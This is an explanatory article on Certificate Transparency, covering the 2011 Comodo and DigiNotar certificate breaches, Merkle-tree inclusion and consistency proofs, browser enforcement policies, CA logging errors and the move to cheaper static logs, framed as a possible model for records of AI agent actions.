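# Certificate Transparency and public transparency logs as models for records of AI agent actions

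## Website certificates, the 2011 break-ins and the idea of a public log

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of the certificates that web browsers use to verify websites' identities. Anyone can read a log. Its operator is supposed only to add entries, and outsiders can catch an operator who alters, removes or hides one. Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, designed the system after attackers obtained false certificates from two issuing companies in 2011. Chrome and other browsers now reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that it was logged.

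Engineers have since built similar logs for software releases, firmware, machine learning models and the keys of encrypted messaging. Since 2025 many people have also proposed them for AI agents, which are AI software that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as calling a service. Such a log would list what agents did, or what they or their operators promised to do. Whether the design would work for agents depends on why it worked on the web. It may have worked because of the cryptography, because browsers refused unlogged certificates, or because somebody could tell a wrong entry from a right one.

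### What a certificate does

When a browser opens a secure (HTTPS) page, it must check that the server it has reached belongs to the owner of the domain name in the address bar. The server keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It uses the private key to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key but nobody else can forge. A valid signature shows the browser that the server holds the private key, but not whose key it is. For that, the browser relies on a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. Certificates are signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue them.

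*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, describes how the browser then checks the site's certificate. The browser carries a list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs), called its trust store, and tries to build a chain of signatures from the certificate up to a CA on that list. It also checks other details, such as the expiry date. If any check fails, the user sees a full-page warning instead of the website.

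Before signing, the CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, agreed between CAs and browser makers, sets the rules for this check. Typically, the CA gives the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's records in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. The CA then looks for the value, which only somebody with control of those records could have put there. Other methods rely on email and are being phased out. Sectigo's *Changelog*, which records that CA's procedures, shows that the company stopped using email addresses from WHOIS, the public register of domain owners, in June 2025 and was discouraging all email checks by March 2026. That followed a ballot to phase out email and telephone methods, which Dickson (2025) put to the Forum in *Voting Period Begins*. Another recent change lets an applicant leave one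 permanent DNS record in place for repeated checks, though according to SwissSign, another CA, an issuer may rely on each check for at most ten days.

These precautions protect a domain only against wrongly issued certificates from the CA that takes them. Browsers accept a certificate for any website from any CA in the trust store, and *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie's 2014 article in the magazine *acmqueue*, pointed out that there were several hundred such organisations. A bank could choose the most careful CA and still be open to impersonation through the least careful one. The attacker also needs control over the victim's traffic, which can be gained, for instance, by tampering with the DNS so that the bank's name leads to the wrong machine. A government or an internet provider may well have that control already.

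### Comodo and DigiNotar

On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into an account at a registration authority, a partner firm that handled certificate requests for the CA Comodo. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker created a new user ID and ordered nine certificates, apparently from a prepared list of targets. Three were for Yahoo's login page, two for Google addresses, and one each for Skype's login, Microsoft's login and Mozilla's site for Firefox add-ons. The ninth had the name "global trustee". An internal check caught the attack almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates by declaring them void in a published list and in its replies to browsers that ask about a certificate's status. It could confirm that the attacker had received one of the certificates, but not the other eight. Most of the traffic came from Iran, and Comodo concluded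 from what it called circumstantial evidence that a state was probably behind the attack.

Revoking the certificates did not reliably protect users, because an attacker who controls a victim's network can also block the browser's status query, and Firefox by default accepted a certificate when it got no answer. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) reports that its developers heard from Comodo on the evening of 16 March, wrote the certificates' serial numbers into Firefox itself to block them, and shipped new versions on 22 March. They considered advising users to require a status reply every time or to stop trusting Comodo, but feared that either would break much of the legitimate web. They also did not disclose the problem until the fix was out, which Mozilla soon called the wrong decision.

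This was the case that went well. The CA noticed, and it told the people concerned.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security firm Fox-IT, describes the break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network segment with the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when staff restored an automated test that had stopped working and it showed more certificates issued than the back office had on record. Over the next eight days, the company found and revoked several batches of false certificates, hired a security consultancy, and came to believe it had contained the break-in.

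It had missed one, for \*.google.com, which is valid for every Google address of that form. From 4 August attackers used this certificate on a large scale to pose as Google. Victims' browsers checked its status with DigiNotar 654,313 times from 298,140 internet addresses, and DigiNotar's server replied "good" every time, the standard reply for a serial number not recorded as revoked. About 95% of the queries came from Iran. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several users can share one address and some older browsers sent no queries. The attackers could probably read many victims' email and steal their passwords.

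A Gmail user in Iran exposed the fraudulent certificate on 28 August, when he posted on a Google support forum that Chrome was refusing to open Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable issuers for Google's own domains (engineers call each entry a pin), and DigiNotar was not on it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. By then it had existed for 50 days, and attackers had been using it heavily for 25.

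Nobody knows how many other false certificates there were. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 and said the list was incomplete. DigiNotar had kept its issuance records on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of them, so the lack of a record did not show that a certificate had never been issued. Browser makers had no full list of certificates to revoke, so they withdrew trust from the whole company. Laurie recalled that this stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically, among other things. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September 2011, little more than three weeks after the forum post.

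Mozilla's experience shows most clearly that domain owners lacked a list of the certificates issued for their domains. In both break-ins the attacker obtained a certificate for addons.mozilla.org. Comodo told Mozilla the next day. DigiNotar revoked some of its false certificates but said nothing for six weeks, as Mozilla complained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*. Mozilla knew which certificates it had requested, so it could have spotted the false one immediately if there had been a list to check. Without one, a domain's owner could learn of a false certificate if the CA disclosed it or a victim happened to notice something odd. Google could also detect false certificates through the pins for its own domains in its browser, but those pins did not protect Yahoo or a small bank.

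### The proposal

On 22 November 2011, less than three months after the forum post, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a way to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Every public certificate would go into a public log, owners would watch the logs for their own domain names, and browsers would eventually reject any certificate that wasn't logged.

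Laurie's 2014 article explains why Google passed over the alternatives. If every site used pins, a site that lost its key before its pin expired would be locked out of its own domain. "Notaries", servers that scan the web and report whether they have seen a certificate before, would make every site that had just renewed its certificate look suspicious, and would require an extra query from the browser on each visit. Publishing keys in a signed version of the DNS would move trust from CAs to domain registries and registrars, whose security record Laurie thought worse, and at least 4% of browsers could not fetch such records. A log needed no extra query when a page loaded and no judgement from the user. It also left the existing CAs in place, which mattered for adoption.

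The specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), followed in June 2013 as RFC 6962, an experimental document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that a later version has formally replaced. It states that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue", which means issuing a certificate that the domain's owner did not authorise or that breaks the rules. An intruder at a CA can still have such a certificate made, and a log will accept it, because the log's operator checks only that the certificate traces back to a recognised CA, a check meant to keep out spam. The specification does not cover what the owner should do on finding a false entry, beyond remarking that there are existing ways to have a certificate revoked. The logs make false certificates visible, but the owner may not look for them and the CA may refuse to act.

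### How a log proves that it only grows

The operator of a public log can fail to disclose a certificate, just as a CA can. Langley conceded on his blog ImperialViolet (2012) that a log alone only moves the problem, but he argued that outsiders can check whether a log is append-only, while they cannot check the inner workings of a CA.

The check uses hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, 32 bytes in the function that RFC 6962 uses. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies data without containing it.

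A Merkle tree applies this to a whole list. In a log with eight certificates, the operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The operator repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left at the top.

```
                      top
                /             \
           h1234               h5678
          /     \             /     \
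       h12       h34       h56       h78
      /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on upwards. The specification puts one byte in front of the data at the bottom level and a different byte at the levels above, so that nobody can pass off an inner hash as an entry. Changing any certificate changes the top hash. The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is a checkpoint, which RFC 6962 and other older texts call a signed tree head.

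Somebody who holds the fourth certificate and a checkpoint can check whether the certificate is in the tree. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h3, h12 and h5678. The checker hashes the certificate to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the top hash in the checkpoint, the certificate is in the tree, because nobody could have found three other values that lead to the same result. The checker does this without seeing the other seven certificates.

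A consistency proof shows that a log has grown only by adding entries to the end. Suppose the checker kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries and the top hash was the hash of h1234 and h56 together. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The checker combines h1234 with h56 to rebuild the old top hash and compares it with the old checkpoint. The checker then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and compares the result with the new checkpoint. If both match, the first six entries are the same and in the same order, because both calculations used the same h1234 and h56, and the log has only added two. If the operator had swapped the second certificate, h1234 would be different, and no set of hashes could match both checkpoints.

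Both proofs stay small as the log grows. An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries contains about log₂ *n* hashes, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a billion certificates, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Without the tree, a checker would have to download the entire log repeatedly and compare copies.

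These calculations do not check whether an entry is true. The false certificate for \*.google.com, had it been logged, would have had a valid inclusion proof like any other entry.

### Who does what

The Educated Guesswork blog post *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) reduces the scheme to three steps: the CA publishes every certificate, domain owners check that they recognise each one published for their names, and anyone relying on a certificate first checks that it is in the log. CAs could in principle publish their own lists, but separate logs spare them the work and give owners a few places to look instead of hundreds. When a CA does not cooperate, the logs can still include any of its certificates that others have found on the web.

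If such logs had been in place in the summer of 2011, the intruder could still have made DigiNotar, the CA, sign a certificate for \*.google.com. But if the intruder had kept the certificate out of the logs, any browser that required logging would have rejected it, because it would have lacked a log's signed promise to include it. The browser, which is the relying party here (the one that acts on the entry), checks only for that promise and cannot tell whether Google wanted the certificate.

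If the intruder does submit the certificate, the browser accepts it and the attack can begin. But the entry is now public, and a monitor can spot it by checking every new entry in the log for false certificates. Google could do this for its own names, or pay a service to do it, and would immediately recognize a DigiNotar certificate for a Google domain as false. Given the dates above, Google could have spotted the certificate in July, before the mass interception began.

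A log operator could help the intruder by signing the promise and then leaving the certificate out of the log. Laurie and Langley accepted that users would be exposed for a while. Catching the operator falls to auditors, who check the log's conduct rather than the certificates. An auditor who finds the promise asks for an inclusion proof once the deadline has passed, and one who holds two checkpoints asks for a consistency proof between them. Under RFC 6962, one party can be both monitor and auditor, and auditors are expected to compare checkpoints because an operator might show different trees to different people. Two checkpoints that both carry the log's signature but that no proof can reconcile are evidence the operator cannot deny.

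## How a certificate is logged, and how browsers came to require it

Suppose a bakery wants a 90-day certificate for its website. The CA first checks that the bakery controls the domain. It also needs evidence that the certificate has been logged, because the browser will check for it, and the most convenient place for that evidence is inside the certificate. But the CA's signature covers everything in the certificate, so the CA can't sign until the logs have returned their evidence, and the logs can't return it until they have received something to log.

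The CA solves this problem with a precertificate, a signed draft containing everything that will be in the certificate except the logs' responses. Under RFC 6962, the CA adds a marker that makes browsers reject the draft, so it can't be used to run a website. The specification also treats the draft as a binding statement of intent, so a CA that signs a false precertificate has mis-issued even if it never issues the certificate.

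Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, describes the remaining steps in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), a post on his blog alt-c. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the entry, called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The CA copies the SCTs into the certificate, signs it and gives it to the bakery. The bakery installs it like any other certificate and doesn't need to know that logs exist.

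When a customer opens the bakery's page, the browser takes the SCTs out of the certificate, rebuilds the data that the logs signed, and checks each signature using the public keys in its built-in list of recognised logs. It does this without contacting any log. If it finds too few valid SCTs, it shows an error page. In September 2018 the check took Chrome a median of 1.1 milliseconds, according to Stark and colleagues.

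A website's server can also deliver SCTs outside the certificate, either by sending them while it sets up the connection or by passing on a status reply that contains them and is signed by the CA. In one week of February 2018, Stark and colleagues found that 52% of the SCTs reaching Chrome were inside certificates and 48% came from servers, mostly those of a few large hosting companies. Nearly every CA now embeds SCTs in its certificates, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency for Site Operators*. DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Change to Chrome's CT policy* that in May 2026 Chrome would stop counting SCTs delivered in status replies. At the time of the announcement, far fewer than one in ten million connections had SCTs delivered this way.

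### Why browsers accept a promise

An inclusion proof would be better evidence than an SCT, but a log can't produce one until it has built a tree that contains the certificate. Educated Guesswork calculates that if a log published one tree a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate, and up to 24. CAs normally issue certificates in seconds. A business that had let its certificate expire could be offline for a day, and CAs would have had a good reason to refuse the scheme.

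The log signs first and updates its tree later. Each log has its own stated deadline for the update, called the maximum merge delay. Apple allows at most 24 hours for logs built to RFC 6962, and one minute for "static" logs, a newer design that Chrome began to accept in 2025.

The drawback is that a log's operator can fail to add a certificate it promised to add. Hiding a false certificate this way requires a dishonest CA and dishonest operators at two logs, or fewer parties if the CA runs a log itself. Hardenize (2021), a company that checks websites' security settings, added that a government could compel several operators in the same country to cooperate, and that a single flaw might expose several logs to attack because most ran the same software at the time.

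Educated Guesswork concludes that the SCT is in effect a countersignature, by which a log confirms that it has seen the certificate, and that the Merkle tree mostly adds a lot of overhead. This is right about the moment of connection, when the browser does no calculation with the tree, but the tree is useful later if a log operator breaks its promise to log a certificate. Every visitor who received the certificate also received the signed SCT, and the operator's signed checkpoints commit it to a tree without the entry. If operators only published lists, one who was caught could add the certificate late and claim it had been there all along. The tree's protection depends on somebody checking, which Chrome does for a small sample of connections.

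### The present rules

The three main browser makers now have almost the same requirements. The table combines Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the rules Apple announced for April 2021 (Clint Wilson, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, 2021), and Mozilla's rules for Firefox (Ben Wilson, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*, 2025).

| | Chrome | Apple | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded SCTs, certificate valid up to 180 days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
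| Embedded SCTs, longer-lived certificate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate log operators | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 2 |
| If the certificate falls short | error page | connection fails | connection fails, with an error page |
| Checking stops without a fresh log list after | 70 days | 60 days | 10 weeks |

Several SCTs from different operators make collusion harder. They also keep websites working when a browser stops accepting a log, because only one of the embedded SCTs has to come from a log the browser still accepts for new certificates. The others may come from logs it has since retired, if those SCTs were issued before the retirement.

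The gap in the last row is deliberate. A browser that nobody has updated for months does not recognise new logs, so it stops checking altogether to avoid rejecting good certificates. Chrome and Firefox publish their time limits, while Apple engineer Bailey Basile gave Apple's in a reply to Tong's *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (2026). Companies can also switch off the check in their staff's browsers, and Chrome skips it for certificates from a private CA that the user or employer has added to the machine.

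Browser policies still differ slightly. Chrome at first accepted an SCT from a static log only if the certificate also had one from an older-style log, in case the untested software failed. In *Discussion*, a message to the Chrome policy mailing list, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping this requirement once several operators were running static logs, and Google's current policy doesn't include it. Apple's policy still did in April 2026.

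### Enforcement in stages, 2015 to 2025

Chrome first required logging for extended-validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the company's legal identity. Google announced the plan in September 2013, and Chromium's documentation dates the requirement to 1 January 2015. An unlogged certificate still worked after that, but Chrome no longer showed the company's name in the address bar. Stark and colleagues found that most CAs started embedding SCTs only in the month before the deadline.

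From 1 June 2016, Chrome rejected new certificates from Symantec, a large CA with a record of mis-issuance, unless Symantec had logged them. From September 2017, any website could ask Chrome to require logged certificates for its own pages. On 24 July 2018, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome 68 began requiring logging for every public certificate issued after 30 April that year. This rule exempted older certificates, and Stark and colleagues acknowledged that a CA could evade it by backdating new ones.

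Apple followed, requiring Certificate Transparency for certificates issued from 15 October 2018. DigiCert (2018) noted that Apple had borrowed its list of logs from Chrome. Firefox took more than six years longer. Its developers had an experimental version by 2018, but it slowed the browser down, and some doubted that the security gain was worth the work. Desktop Firefox began enforcing the requirement with version 135 in 2025 (Mozilla, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Firefox for Android followed with version 145, according to MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers.

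Browsers phased in the logging requirement slowly because if a browser rejects too many working websites, people learn to ignore its warnings or move to a competitor. Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured the breakage using statistics from Chrome installations and separate error reports from users who had agreed to send them.

Symantec's certificates were the first large test of enforcement. In one week of September 2016, shortly after enforcement reached ordinary users, logging failures made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome. Many came from an option Symantec offered customers who wanted to keep internal names private, which removed full domain names from the logged version of a certificate. Several popular public websites had selected it by accident. By mid-October the share had fallen to 0.3%.

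The figures for the general rule come from early September 2018, when Chrome required logging for 42.6% of secure connections and 99.5% of those complied. Chrome blocked the rest, which were about one in 500 of all secure connections. Some blocked connections only load an advertising tracker, so blocking them doesn't break the page. Logging failures accounted for 3.4% of certificate errors on pages that people had tried to open, up from 0.02% in February. The error reports covered 119 websites in a week of July and 9,649 in a week of September. The ten websites that caused the most errors in September all served certificates with no SCTs, and eight of them were government sites.

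Users clicked through 49% of Chrome's warnings about logging, compared with 28% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass. In July 2018 they clicked through only about 5% of warnings about phishing or malicious software. Stark and colleagues also read 75 threads on Chrome's help forum, many of them about a bug in late 2016 that made old copies of Chrome reject properly logged certificates. In 60% of the threads, somebody suggested or tried a wrong remedy, such as disabling antivirus software. In 19%, users noted that the site worked in another browser. A real attack with an unlogged certificate would have looked the same to them, and until Apple and Mozilla also required logging, switching browsers would have let the attacker through.

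The study gives good evidence that browsers could introduce the requirement without much damage. It attributes this to the small number of organisations that had to act. One CA could make all its customers compliant, whereas pinning needed every website owner to get a difficult setting right, and few tried. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, 42% of those that complied in January 2018 used certificates obtained by the hosting company Cloudflare. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, although browsers mostly did not require this.

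### Who decides which logs count

Google and Apple each decide which logs their software recognises. A log's operator applies to both, and each company monitors the log for a while before listing it. Apple can reject or retire any log at its discretion. Mozilla has no application process, and Firefox takes its list of logs from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, although Mozilla reserves the right to disqualify a log itself. Microsoft's Edge also uses Chrome's list.

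The CA/Browser Forum has little say in whether certificates are logged. Its Baseline Requirements cover how CAs issue certificates but do not oblige CAs to log them. The requirements include details such as which certificates may sign a precertificate, which Ayer (2026) mentions in *static-ct-api v1.1.0* when explaining a change to static logs.

Google originally had more control, because Chrome required at least one SCT from a log that Google ran. Few others ran logs at first, and the rule gave Google a copy of every certificate that Chrome would accept, so a CA could not hide one by colluding with outside logs. The rule also made CAs depend on Google's servers to issue certificates for the web's most popular browser. Hardenize called Google "a single point of failure for the entire Web PKI" (the system of website certificates). A commenter in *Security Research*, a thread on the forum of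 the CA Let's Encrypt, recalled that a Google log outage in November 2018 had stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates.

O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that Google would no longer require an SCT from a Google log for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Chrome would accept SCTs from any two recognised log operators. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, connects the change to the sample checks that Chrome had been introducing since March 2021. These let Google look for certificates that any log had failed to include after issuing SCTs for them.

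Most CAs have kept their old logging habits even though the requirement to use a Google log has ended. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the SCTs in each day's new certificates and found that only Let's Encrypt spread its requests evenly over the available logs. Other CAs mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. An engineer at Google's own CA replied that its submission software still needed updating for the end of the requirement.

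The usual defence of giving two companies this much power is that nobody else could have made CAs take part. Educated Guesswork, which is otherwise critical of the system, explains that logging gave a CA extra work and no benefit it could sell, because it did not make that CA's customers any safer from an attacker who went to a different CA. It mainly made the CA's own mistakes easier to see. Google could threaten to reject unlogged certificates, but only once enough CAs had joined that carrying out the threat wouldn't ruin Chrome. The rush before the 2015 deadline supports this account. Cloudflare is a partial exception, since it logged voluntarily, but it is a very large company that had invested in the system.

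The defence is convincing on why browsers should require logging. It doesn't show that the same companies must also choose the logs, let alone that one of the logs had to be Google's, and the system has continued without the Google requirement. Mozilla could run its own list of logs but chooses not to, presumably because of the work.

Dependence on Google's list has also caused trouble outside browsers. Some app developers used software libraries that checked SCTs against the list without Google's permission, and their apps broke when Google changed it. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* describes the response. Google froze the copies that these libraries download and offered to add two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can obtain. Developers could then produce SCTs for apps they couldn't update, although those SCTs would not be evidence of logging.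 Google also planned deliberate outages of up to four hours each between July and November 2026 to alert developers it couldn't otherwise reach. In *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, one developer asked Google to exempt two logs because the outages would cut off "millions of active users".

### Sixteen CAs and the wrong logs

Google and Apple keep separate lists of accepted logs, so CAs have to find logs that are on both. In April 2021, just after Apple changed its rules, four CAs issued tens of thousands of certificates that Apple's next software versions would reject (SSLMate, *Tens of Thousands of GoDaddy Certificates Will Break in macOS 11.4*). One of the four, GoDaddy, made another mistake on 30 May 2025, when it issued certificates that could fail in Safari (Ayer, *GoDaddy Issues Thousands of Certificates That Don't Work in Safari (again)*). It had sent 5,070 precertificates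 to a log that was not meant to take certificates with such late expiry dates (*Wyvern 2026h1 contains certificates beyond expiry range*, 2025).

The failures Ayer reported in December 2025 were broader. Each log takes only certificates that expire within a certain period, usually six months, so CAs have to move to new logs twice a year. Google and Apple publish machine-readable lists of logs and mark the ones CAs should use as "usable". Logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 had to be ready by 29 November 2025, and four of them weren't. Google had added its own two logs to Chrome's list 40 days late because somebody had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. DigiCert's two logs were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not find out why because Apple has no public record of applications.

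Although plenty of other logs were ready on both lists, 16 CAs relied on the four that weren't and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected. A week after Ayer first published his findings, five of the CAs had fixed their systems. The other eleven had all issued more broken certificates within the previous two days.

Two of the 16 also damaged SCTs while copying them. Static logs put data in an SCT field that older logs leave empty. Cybertrust Japan left the field empty, and NAVER copied the data without decoding it. Both errors meant that the log's signature no longer matched, so browsers ignored the SCTs. Ayer thought NAVER would almost certainly have noticed its error if it had checked the SCTs before using them.

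All of these certificates were in the public logs, and Ayer found them by searching his company's 51-terabyte copy. Browsers rejected them because the evidence of logging was in the wrong form, and this hurt website owners who had done nothing wrong. Automatic rejection is powerful because it requires no judgement about the certificate, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish a CA's mistake from an attack.

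### Unlogged certificates and software that never checks

A CA that breaks the rules for issuing certificates must normally publish an incident report and answer questions, and browsers may stop trusting it after repeated failures. Ayer expected no such reports from the 16. Chrome does not load a site whose certificate has too few SCTs, but its policy does not count the certificate as mis-issued. CAs were also free to sell unlogged certificates to customers who didn't need them to work in browsers. DigiCert let customers keep certificates out of the logs if the domain names were sensitive for branding, privacy or network security reasons.

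Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for a certificate authority (CA) to stay in Chrome's trust store. The policy had recommended logging precertificates within 24 hours, but from 15 June 2026 it requires a CA to enter every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the matching certificate. A CA that breaks this rule must publicly disclose the breach as an incident, and Google can remove the CA from the trust store.

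DigiCert withdrew its opt-out on 1 June and advised customers who wanted to keep names private to use a private CA. It also told them that Google required CAs to log final certificates, but in Google's text this is only a recommendation. DigiCert took the text to mean that every public certificate must be logged, although read literally it doesn't cover a CA that issues a certificate without first making a precertificate. The new requirement is also less strict than the browser check, since one log is enough to satisfy it, while Chrome still won't load a page whose certificate lacks SCTs from two log operators.

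The duty matters most for software that never checks SCTs. Checking is rare outside browsers, Apple's system and Android. Apple's system checks SCTs for every app's secure connections. Android has offered a built-in check since version 16, and Google advises app developers against attempting the check on older versions. Server programs that connect to other servers generally accept an unlogged certificate from a trusted CA. Entrust Datacard's *Apple Will Soon Require Certificate Transparency for All Public SSL/TLS Certificates* (2018) told customers that a missing log entry might not matter for such connections.

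These programs are protected from unlogged certificates only if the CA follows Google's rule. An intruder who can make a CA sign certificates, as happened at DigiNotar, has no reason to follow it, and a server program that checks only the CA's signature would accept the unlogged certificate.

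## Building, paying for and losing a log

Browsers can require logging only if organisations are willing to run logs, and few organisations are. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, names five organisations whose logs together record most of the world's certificates: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. One reason is cost. Let's Encrypt was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its logs in the cloud when it decided to replace them with a cheaper kind.

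### Why the database became a problem

A log built to RFC 6962 is a program backed by a database. To get an inclusion proof, a client sends the hash of a certificate. The program looks up the certificate's position in the tree and returns the hashes that make up the proof. It also uses the database to answer requests for consistency proofs and batches of entries.

The program can seldom reuse a proof. Cox (2019) points out in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that an inclusion proof depends on both the entry and the size of the tree. The proofs for two neighbouring entries share most of their hashes, but a cache (a store of recent replies) must still treat them as separate items.

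*End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt gave up on this design. Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013. It had already split its logs so that each database covered only six months of expiry dates, but each database still held 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log had failed when it reached the database software's 16-tebibyte limit. Readers who tried to copy a whole log often overloaded the database. When Let's Encrypt limited their requests, they could only read the entries slowly, which made the log less useful for finding false certificates quickly.

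An RFC 6962 log issues an SCT before it adds the entry, so a backlog builds up if the log accepts certificates faster than its database can absorb them. If the backlog exceeds the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours, the log has broken its signed promises and browsers may drop it. Aas wrote that this had happened to several important logs. Let's Encrypt set 30 November 2025 as the last day for new entries in its old logs and 28 February 2026 as the day it would shut them down.

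### A log made of files

The replacement logs follow a specification called static-ct-api. Valsorda developed the design with Let's Encrypt and announced it in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (2024). Valsorda's Sunlight and Google's TesseraCT are software for running such logs. CAs submit certificates to these logs as before, but readers get ordinary files that any web server or cloud storage service can deliver without computing anything.

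Cox, who described the method in 2019, compared it to the way Google Maps cuts the globe into tiles. In a static log, each tile is a file of up to 256 hashes. The tiles at level 0 contain the hashes of the entries. If you hash the 256 hashes in a full tile in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat for eight rounds in total, you get one hash, which goes in a tile at level 1. A full tile at level 1 therefore covers 65,536 entries, and one at level 2 covers about 16.8 million. The log doesn't store the intermediate hashes, because anyone can recalculate them. It stores the certificates in separate files, also 256 at a time.

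Suppose a log has 100,663,296 entries, which is exactly 6 × 256³, and a reader wants an inclusion proof for entry 70,000,000, counting from zero. Dividing 70,000,000 by 256 gives 273,437 with a remainder of 128, so the entry's hash is at position 128 in tile 273,437 of level 0. Dividing 273,437 by 256 gives the tile and position at level 1, and so on upwards. The reader needs four files, whose names here follow the rules in *paths.go*, part of Google's code for tiled logs:

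| Level | File | Hashes in the file | Position on the entry's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tile/0/x273/437 | 256 | 128 |
| 1 | tile/1/x001/068 | 256 | 29 |
| 2 | tile/2/004 | 256 | 44 |
| 3 | tile/3/000.p/6 | 6 | 4 |

The reader reduces the first tile to one hash and checks that it matches the hash at position 29 in the second tile. The same check links the second tile to the third and the third to the fourth. Finally, the reader combines the six hashes in the last tile and compares the result with the top hash in the checkpoint. If everything matches, the entry is in the tree and nobody has tampered with the files on the way. (With a less convenient log size, the reader would also need the incomplete tiles at the right-hand edge of the tree.)

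The four files come to 24,768 bytes. An RFC 6962 log would have sent 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, so the reader downloads about 30 times as much. But the upper tiles are useful for many other proofs. Full tiles never change, and all readers request the same ones, so caches can deliver most of them cheaply.

A reader needs the entry's number to find the right tiles. A static log puts that number in the SCT, in the field that Cybertrust Japan and NAVER got wrong.

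The log can do this because it adds the entry before it signs the SCT. It puts each submitted precertificate in a pool with other new arrivals. The next step is called sequencing. In Sunlight's original setup, the log closes the pool once a second, numbers the entries, calculates the new hashes, writes the tiles and publishes a checkpoint. It then signs the SCTs and sends them to the CAs, which wait about 0.7 seconds on average. The SCT is still formally a promise to add the entry, although the log has already added it. Valsorda hoped that browsers would eventually check inclusion proofs themselves and do without SCTs.

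Sunlight also stores its latest checkpoint separately and publishes a new one only if it builds on that copy. An operator who accidentally starts the same log twice therefore can't sign two conflicting histories.

### About $10,000 a year

Valsorda's firm, Geomys, runs a static log called Tuscolo, partly to show how cheaply a log can be run. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025) puts the cost at £7,760 ($10,350) a year. Of this, £6,000 pays for space in a London data centre, bandwidth and support. The rest is the cost of a £5,250 refurbished server, spread over about three years. When it was announced, Tuscolo was receiving every certificate that Let's Encrypt issued. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that nearly a year later the log was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gibibytes of disk space.

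Valsorda wrote *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* to recruit other operators. He recommends one server with 1 terabyte of storage and a plan to expand to 3, since the largest six-month log has had 1.93 billion entries. Browsers require a log to be available 99% of the time over three months, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime, so one person working office hours could probably manage it. The operator must never lose an entry for which the log has signed an SCT. Backups can't ensure this, because restoring yesterday's copy would remove everything added since.

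Tiles explain at most part of the hundredfold difference between these figures, because Let's Encrypt rented cloud services, while Geomys owns its machine and donates its staff's time. MerkleMap, a certificate search service that refuses to read static logs, makes a similar criticism in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in Amazon's database service would cost $27,600 a year. It thinks the whole database should cost at most $200,000 there, and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. Aas blamed both the storage and the large, fast machines needed to serve readers, but he gave no breakdown, so nobody outside Let's Encrypt can tell how much of the million dollars was due to the old design.

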